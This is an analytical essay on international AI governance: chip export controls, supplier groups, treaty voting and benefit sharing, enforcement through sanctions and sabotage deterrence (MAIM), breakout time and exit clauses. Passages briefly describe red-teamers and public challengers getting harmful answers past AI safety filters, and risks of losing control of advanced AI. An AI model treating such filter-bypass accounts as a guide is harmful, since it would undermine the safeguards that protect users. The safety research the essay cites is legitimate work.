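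Suppose a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in common software, and its developer gives access only to trusted defenders. If anyone can download a comparable model after a lag of L months, and hospitals and power companies need D months to install the repairs, these organizations are exposed for D − L months. With a lag of three months and repairs that take nine, the exposure lasts six months. A lag of seven months would reduce it to two. Defenses against biological threats take longer to develop. Western countries approved their first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

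Governments can partly control the lag. If the American and Chinese governments both required a six-month delay before the release of the weights of models above a certain capability, most of the world's strongest open models would appear later. The requirement would have much less effect if only one country imposed it.

### Non-proliferation as a strategy

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting AI that could help them build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. They also propose deterring rival states and competing with them economically.

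Hendrycks and his co-authors compare advanced chips to fissile material and propose that governments track the location of every chip. Exporters would need licences, officials would check that chips had arrived, and chips could contain features that disable them outside approved places. Developers would guard their models' weights against thieves and disloyal employees. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use, and verify the identity of customers, such as biologists, who have a good reason to ask about dangerous subjects. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China could cooperate, since neither gains if terrorists use AI to acquire weapons.

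Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, rejects the approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that the first model with a new ability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, so governments would have to police ever smaller amounts of computing. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to strengthen their defences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work even after a capability has spread.

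The arithmetic supports Toner. If the computation a model requires falls to a third each year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. The November rule lets a data centre provide 760 chips to Chinese customers without this licence, and those chips could do that much computation in under seven weeks. But her buffer also depends on somebody holding the capability back in the meantime, and defences against biological weapons may take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Export controls and security are worth having to gain this time, provided governments use it for vaccines and software repairs, but they are a poor basis for a permanent monopoly.

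### Two groups of suppliers

Chip controls work better when all the suppliers apply them, and nuclear suppliers have coordinated their export controls since the 1970s. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published guidelines for nuclear exports in 1978 and now has 48 members, including China. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each member issues its own licences. Since 1992 members have generally required a buyer without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections at all its nuclear sites, although in 2008 they exempted India under American pressure.

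The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and a long list of goods with both civilian and military uses, including some chips and chipmaking equipment. Its 42 members include Russia but not China or Taiwan. Members agree on the list by consensus, but each decides for itself what to license. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many changes to the list, so the United States and several allies have gone outside the arrangement to adopt new controls on chip technology.

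The Nuclear Suppliers Group had two advantages: its list of controlled goods was narrower, and Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. Its controls still failed to stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, bought parts from companies in several countries and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

An AI suppliers' group could follow either example, depending on what it controlled. China is the main target of the chip controls, so it would not join a group that enforced them, and if it did join, it could block them as Russia does. A chip group would have to consist of the United States and a few partners, with an informal arrangement for Taiwan. A group that restricted the release of weights useful for biological weapons would need to include China, whose companies publish many of the best open models.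 China might accept this restriction more readily than chip controls because it would also bind American companies.

### What poorer countries stand to lose

Supplier controls let the countries that already have a technology decide who else may get it. Unlike the nuclear treaty, which promised peaceful technology and eventual disarmament in return, export controls promise the buyer nothing. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company can install chips in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian competitor can. If Brazilian researchers then rent from the American company, the rule has made Brazil more dependent on a foreign supplier.

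Foreign users can also lose rented access. The Commerce Department's request to Anthropic in June was short-lived, but it showed them how quickly the US government could try to shut them out. Open weights protect a country against this because a downloaded model cannot be recalled, which is also why they worry security officials. A hospital in Kenya that has downloaded a model can adapt it to local languages and keep using it whatever the US government decides. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents Chinese releases as bridging a global "intelligence gap". China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to say so, but the releases do benefit users.

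Even when their weights are public, the largest models are expensive to run. The weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits each, would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, which cost about $750,000, and running the model would take more. Most institutions in poorer countries will therefore depend on smaller models or on somebody else's data centre. A ban on releasing the weights of only the very largest models would harm them less than it first appears, until smaller models gained the same abilities.

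Those who defend the restrictions on security grounds reply that poorer countries would also suffer if dangerous abilities were released without controls. A ministry with three security engineers will repair its systems more slowly than an American bank, and a country with few laboratories will detect an epidemic later. This is a good argument for withholding a few dangerous abilities, but it does not justify a general limit on chips for farming or medical research. It would be more persuasive if poorer countries helped decide which abilities were too dangerous to release.

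Several compromises would reduce the conflict. Governments could exempt small orders. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let buyers in most countries import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough for a university but not for frontier training. Developers could give defenders everywhere, including in poorer countries, access to a model some months before publishing its weights. They could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out texts on dangerous biology. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, although they could still use such information when a user supplied it.

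China's draft offers a different compromise by making licensing easier for members of its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization when they work together to build skills or share technology. Countries that join would have wider access, but they would depend on Beijing's permission instead of Washington's.

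## How an agreement could share votes and benefits

Access to chips and models gives a poorer country little security if the United States or China can withdraw it at will. To benefit from a treaty, such a country would also need some say in how the treaty works. Several existing bodies guarantee the strongest states a seat without giving any of them a veto. The best precedent for sharing benefits is the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That bargain would be harder to repeat for AI, partly because the chips and models offered to a country for joining could also help it break the rules.

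### Who gets a vote

The simplest rule gives every state one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. If all 193 members voted, a two-thirds majority would take 129 votes. The 118 countries that had joined none of the seven main AI initiatives by 2024 could almost supply those votes alone. Poorer countries would gain most, but the United States and China would probably refuse the rule, because others could outvote them on limits that mainly restrict American and Chinese companies. Parties to the UN climate convention also have one vote each, but they have never agreed which decisions a majority can make. They therefore decide by consensus, which lets a few governments hold up decisions.

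Votes can also depend on a state's economic weight. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on how much it pays in. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. Weighting votes by compute would give the United States far more power. It has received 72% of AI compute since 2022, enough to win any two-thirds vote by itself.

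| Body | Members | Votes needed for important decisions | States that can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 | Two thirds of those voting | None |
| IMF | 191 | 85% of weighted votes for the biggest decisions | United States |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine, with no permanent member against | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | A simple majority, or two thirds on some matters | None |
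| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Two thirds of all members | None |
| MIRI draft's Executive Council | 2 at first | Both | United States, China |

The outgoing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designates 13 members of the next board, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. All the agency's member states elect the other 22 by region. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Either country could have vetoed the finding in the Security Council.

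The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean 26 of the 41 seats on its council. Decisions on matters of substance need 28 votes, so these regions are two short of passing one alone, and the other 15 members can block one if they vote together. Each region gives some of its seats to countries with large chemical industries, 16 in total. An AI council could copy this by reserving some seats in each region for the countries with the most data centres or chip factories.

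### The two-member council in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on superintelligence run by the United States and China. They would form an Executive Council that sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the head of a technical body and can veto that body's decisions. Every active decision would need both countries' votes. The two countries could add members later, and could invite others to debates without giving them a vote. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

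Other countries would notice this arrangement most when they trained their own models. Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a model on medical records with 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The run would fall in the monitored range, so the university would have to show its code and data to the technical body. Unless that body had exempted medical models, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, on site, though Brazil would have no equivalent power over a run in California.

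Scher and colleagues defend the small council as quick and realistic, since no limit can work without these two countries. They also model it on the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes, so the comparison is weak. Under the draft, only council members pay for the regular budget, which spares poorer countries that cost. To attract other states, they suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions where those offers are not enough. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips.

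Proposals for a UN body are much less developed. Neither the Call for Control nor Singapore's idea of a framework convention includes a voting rule yet. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards, but its leadership and governance were still unsettled.

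One compromise would let the United States and China veto limits on their own developers, a power they would insist on anyway, while a wider council with regional seats decided who receives chips, training and money.

### What members could receive

Access to models that stay on their owners' servers is the cheapest benefit to provide. Companies could charge less in poor countries, or governments could pay part of the price. Dennis, Manning and colleagues calculate in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT would take at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Lower prices would not help the third of the world's population without reliable internet access.

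Shared compute would let local developers adapt models to their own languages and diseases. Governments could pool money for a common data centre, or buy time on commercial ones for researchers who cannot afford it. Renting also lets the provider check what customers are running. But compute does little good without people who can use it. The South Centre said in July that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion." Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there as of 2022. Training programmes would therefore have to come with jobs in the trainees' own countries.

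Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, such as electricity or schools. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to raise it. AI companies could promise in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Governments could also tax the companies and increase foreign aid, though in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income.

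### A joint laboratory

The most ambitious proposals would have countries build frontier AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for the United States and its allies to buy a world-leading computing cluster jointly with private companies and train a model on it. The partnership could give users in member countries access through a central service, or transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country. Transferring it would make members less dependent on Washington, but every country would then have a copy of the weights to guard.

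Scholefield and colleagues also cite MAGIC, a 2023 proposal for an international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. An allied laboratory would exclude China and could speed up the race. MAGIC would end the race, but only if both powers first closed or handed over their own frontier projects.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows how countries in an AI agreement could share costs and control. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on its council. Its budget is under $2 billion a year, about 0.3% of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on computing clusters in 2026. An AI laboratory with that budget could do useful safety research, but it could not keep up with the leading AI developers unless governments stopped everyone else from building more advanced systems.

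### What governments have put forward

In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global AI fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). In July the South Centre still described the fund as "proposed". A 2025 UN report lists only voluntary ways to pay for it, including joint financing with development banks, debt relief for countries that invest in AI skills, and bonds that raise money now against later donor pledges, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Bonds could bring the spending forward, but donors would still have to repay them.

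Actual commitments have been much smaller. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed $100 million to AI for development in Africa. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have since begun their AI 10 Billion Initiative with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*), but the 10 billion in its name is a fundraising target. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes further AI funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. None of this money depends on a country accepting limits on frontier AI, so it does not yet give countries a reason to join a treaty.

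### How the ozone treaties won over poorer countries

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs, because they could not agree on any. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

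The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the caps. Rich countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it from mid-1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could meet each deadline ten years later. The protocol could take effect once 11 states accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it did so in January 1989.

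China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make many millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay for more expensive substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed in London to end the use of CFCs altogether and created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of complying. For example, if a factory line for a new coolant costs $3 million and one for CFCs would have cost $2 million, the fund can pay the difference. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund, and a contested decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group.

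The Montreal Protocol's trade limits made it expensive for countries to stay out. Parties stopped buying CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid these limits by proving that it met the same standards.

The treaty now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 parties have ratified it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and the fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 developing countries.

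Even this fund has trouble raising money. Its previous three-year budget was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the talks. An expert panel estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reports. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. The Secretariat considers this adequate, though it is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. A poorer country joining an AI treaty should therefore expect donors to renegotiate funding every few years.

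### What the ozone bargain had that AI lacks

Companies could replace CFCs at a modest cost. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, backed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. A specialised model can replace a frontier model for some jobs, such as reading X-rays, but no known substitute has a frontier model's general abilities without its dangers.

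The United States also had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the limits at about $21 billion and the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $3 trillion. Even acting alone, the country would have gained more than $1 trillion. The current administration thinks the country would lose by limiting AI alone, because doing so would help China catch up.

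The Montreal Protocol could give developing countries ten extra years to comply because damage to the ozone layer built up gradually and their share of it was small. A single AI training run, however, could be dangerous. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold within ten years. An AI treaty could give poorer countries more time to set up testing bodies or start paying contributions, but the main limit would have to apply to them from the start.

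Negotiators could still borrow the Montreal Protocol's method of tightening limits. Its parties can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries, and the change binds all parties without new ratifications. A compute cap would need frequent changes of this kind. Trade limits could work too, since few companies make advanced chips, but they would not stop a country from using models it had already downloaded.

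### Speed, inclusion and the spread of danger

The Montreal Protocol began with the main users of ozone-depleting chemicals and offered substantial funding three years later. An AI agreement could start equally fast, but a similar entry rule, based on shares of compute, would need care. The United States has 72% of recent compute and China only about 10%, so a treaty could take effect without China if the rule required two-thirds of compute, and in theory even if it required 90%. Naming both countries in the rule would be simpler.

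Leaving funding until later is riskier for poorer countries now than it was in 1987. China and India could demand a fund because the refrigerators they were expected to build might have cancelled out other countries' cuts. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might have similar leverage over AI through chips and data centres, but most African countries would not. They would do better to get the fund and its voting rules into the first treaty, while the great powers still want signatures. This need not take long if negotiators settle who decides and who pays, and leave individual projects for later.

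What the fund buys would matter for safety. At $30,000 per chip, $3 billion would pay for 100,000 H100s, not counting buildings or electricity. Divided among the 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives, that is about 850 chips each. Running at 40% of full speed, 850 chips could in about five weeks perform 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the level at which the MIRI draft bans new models.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that a body created to widen access might spread dangerous technology, and that poorer populations face obstacles much deeper than a lack of access. Dennis and colleagues add that more competitors at the frontier could pressure developers to test less. These are good reasons to begin with hosted models, skills and electricity, then offer rented compute that the provider can monitor. Physical chips could follow once inspectors can check their use. Publishing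 the weights of the most capable models would be the riskiest step, because nobody could reverse it.

The safer forms of sharing are also the easiest to withdraw. Members could reduce this risk by keeping services in at least two countries and by requiring the wider council to vote, on grounds written into the treaty, before any supplier cuts a member off.

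## How violations would be punished and how an agreement would end

A country that breaks an agreement could be cut off from chips and hosted models, which is one of the milder penalties. Stronger ones range from sanctions to air strikes. Most of these have taken years to change a government's behaviour, while a country whose AI chips are still installed might need only weeks to break a limit on training. Drafters would also have to decide when the limit should end, and they would find little to copy in older arms treaties.

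### Exposure, lost benefits and sanctions

The mildest penalty is a public accusation. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, did not allow that kind of radar so far inland. The Soviet government denied a violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Exposure eventually worked, helped by new leaders in Moscow and clear photographic evidence. Accusations are weaker when the evidence is hidden. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United States and Russia accuse each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors to settle the matter.

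Other countries can also withdraw benefits. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test. Indian engineers kept building reactors based on the Canadian design, and India tested more bombs in 1998. A country that rents AI that runs on foreign servers would feel a cutoff much sooner, perhaps within hours. But the United States and China have their own chips and models, so this penalty would hurt them least.

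Sanctions on Iran had a larger effect, but they worked slowly. The Security Council imposed the first in December 2006, after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, and the United States and Europe later restricted its oil sales and banks. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 before it agreed to limits in 2015 and gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Sanctions that take nearly nine years to produce an agreement would be too slow for an AI treaty.

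### North Korea and the veto

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. (Finke says six months, but the treaty's text says three.) North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that only one day's notice remained. Finke reports that many parties, including the United States, still do not recognise the withdrawal.

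The IAEA referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. China, which can veto any resolution, opposed sanctions, and the Council did nothing until 2006, when North Korea tested long-range missiles and then a nuclear device. The Council imposed sanctions that year and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. China and Russia vetoed another round in 2022. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices and still has its weapons.

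Negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal found a partial way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty should copy the idea because it settles the penalty before anyone knows who the violator will be, although it cannot make a great power enforce a penalty it opposes.

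The MIRI draft has the same weakness, since the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. If either violated the agreement, the main penalty it would face is that the other would stop complying too.

### Sabotage, force and the loss of inspections

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept expanding its program.

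Military force did far more damage. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

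The attacks also ended most inspections. Iran has not let the IAEA return to the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Before the first attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and it has not said what happened to that stockpile. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

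Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under continuous attack, as quoted in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by its state broadcaster, Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical reason now keeps inspectors out. Iran's argument is reasonable for a site that may be bombed again, but it does not explain why the government has not accounted for the uranium.

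The strikes set back the plants that outsiders knew about, but left outsiders knowing much less about everything else. The same tradeoff would probably be worse for AI. Missiles can destroy a data centre, but its owner may already have copied the model's weights to another country, and no inspector would be there to find out.

Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, their full draft lets parties sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. They justify these attacks as self-defence. However, the United Nations Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject strikes against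 a danger that has not yet appeared.

### Why breakout time may be short

Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach the forbidden capability once it starts violating an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months, so that other governments would have time to respond.

AI may allow much less time, because chips running a permitted model can quickly be switched to training a forbidden one. Suppose a government expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, the chips would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. The draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself, long enough for the data centre to do 17 times the computation allowed for one training run.

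Superintelligence might take many experiments and new methods, not just one large training run, so the breakout time to a truly dangerous model could be much longer, though nobody knows by how much. Scher and colleagues concede that the breakout time might still be too short for others to intervene. They estimate that if governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would then lose the use of today's models, which the draft is meant to preserve.

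Under some proposals, each party would hold digital keys that the others' AI hardware needs to run, and could stop that hardware by withholding them. Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume it will exist. It would make enforcement almost immediate, but it would also let a rival shut down a country's AI services during an unrelated dispute. Governments would therefore want strict limits on when anyone could use the keys.

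### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose export controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they also argue that states would police one another without a treaty. They expect rivals to disable a project that is close to building superintelligence, because the country running it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring devastating retaliation.

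Under MAIM, a state would start by spying on the project. It might then secretly tamper with the training data or weights, openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer could not realistically protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance.

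Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails partly because a nuclear strike is an unmistakable trigger. Hendrycks and his co-authors' best candidate for a trigger in AI is fully automated AI research. MIRI replies that AI will take over research gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps. It adds that the last stretch might be too fast for anyone to respond.

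Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. *Refining MAIM* reports that in tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI but never stopped it. A state that wanted to do more than slow a rival would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, with a greater risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects become hard to hack, missiles may be the only threat left.

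*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also reject the nuclear comparison as a test, because sabotage stops a project before it succeeds and so works even if nobody identifies the saboteur.

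Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a harder objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its AI project whether it abandons the project or a rival destroys it, so the threat of destruction gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to open the project would reveal its intentions. Their reply is a good argument that threats can slow a race, but a weaker argument that threats can prevent one.

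The power grid is also an imperfect precedent, because attacking a grid requires a government decision, while a company could automate its research gradually without any official deciding to cross a threshold. A treaty could supply a clearer trigger, such as an undeclared data centre above a certain size, and the threat of sabotage would then support the agreement instead of replacing it. MIRI likewise recommends setting the threshold earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute.

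Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely MAIM is to slow American AI by at least six months. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- 60% that China would then carry out sabotage on that scale
- 60% that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war

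The result is about 25%. Raising each probability by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten points gives 15%. The probabilities are one analyst's guesses, but by those guesses, MAIM is a poor substitute for an agreement.

Two RAND proposals would lower the temptation to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. That resilience would conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining easy to disable.

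### What can end a treaty

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, compared the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these terms would end the whole treaty once the parties had achieved something, such as overcoming a danger. They mainly cover a party that wants to leave early.

Some arms treaties included ways to end them. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a term of 15 years, which the parties could extend. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one party's notice could end the treaty for everyone after a minimum period. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on battleships lapsed at the end of 1936. Treaties with such terms can end because a set date arrives or one party wants to leave, whether or not the danger has passed.

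Leaving out a withdrawal clause makes a treaty legally harder to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without one generally cannot leave unless the others consent or the parties meant to allow it. But governments that fear losing their freedom may refuse to sign, or break the treaty later.

Finke grades each possible condition for raising or ending an AI agreement's compute cap on four criteria. Finke considers the most important to be accuracy, which is whether the condition tracks the real danger. Next, in order, are sovereignty, a state's freedom to change its mind; verifiability, whether everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition; and precedent, or past success.

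| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness (expert consensus or safety milestones) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
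| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

It is easy to check whether a fixed term has ended, but the end date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the last year buying chips and preparing large training runs. An extraordinary-events clause lets a government leave in response to events, but its use is harder to check because each government judges for itself what is extraordinary. The United States used one to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states.

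Finke grades expert consensus and safety milestones together, but they have different weaknesses. A council of experts could weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but governments might disagree with it about how to compare, say, mass unemployment with the risk of rogue AI, and resent giving it the decision. A written milestone leaves less to argue about, but companies would work to pass the test whether or not their systems were safe.

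One of Finke's examples shows how a milestone could mislead. Researchers paid people to try to defeat filters that block dangerous answers. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that required only the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

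### Five years, and four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

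Like the ozone treaties, the arrangement leaves the details until later, but its AI limits would apply from the first day. Its weakness is that an extension needs the parties' agreement, so a government that wants to race could refuse until the five years run out. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties might be enough, which would help only if the group did not include that government. The MIRI draft has no end date, so its limits would continue by default. That is safer if AI is still dangerous, but governments would have to promise much more when they sign.

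Finke bases the four-month notice period on how long data centres take to build. If a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a site for them, the parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI data, the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre was 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier site had taken about four. Finke chose the shorter figure. Four months is also shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

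The reasoning holds if the limit is high and the parties notice the site early. If the outsider needs 12 months to build the site and a party gives notice after two, the party may start training six months before the site is finished. If the outsider needs only four months, the party may not start until two months after the site is ready. The wait would be longer if the site were built faster than those in the April data.

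The reasoning fails if the limit is low, because the outsider could put 1,000 H100s in an existing building and reach the MIRI draft's cap in about a month, long before a party's four months had passed. Finke acknowledges that construction would be quicker if the restricted data centres were small, and that good chip monitoring could give the parties more warning.

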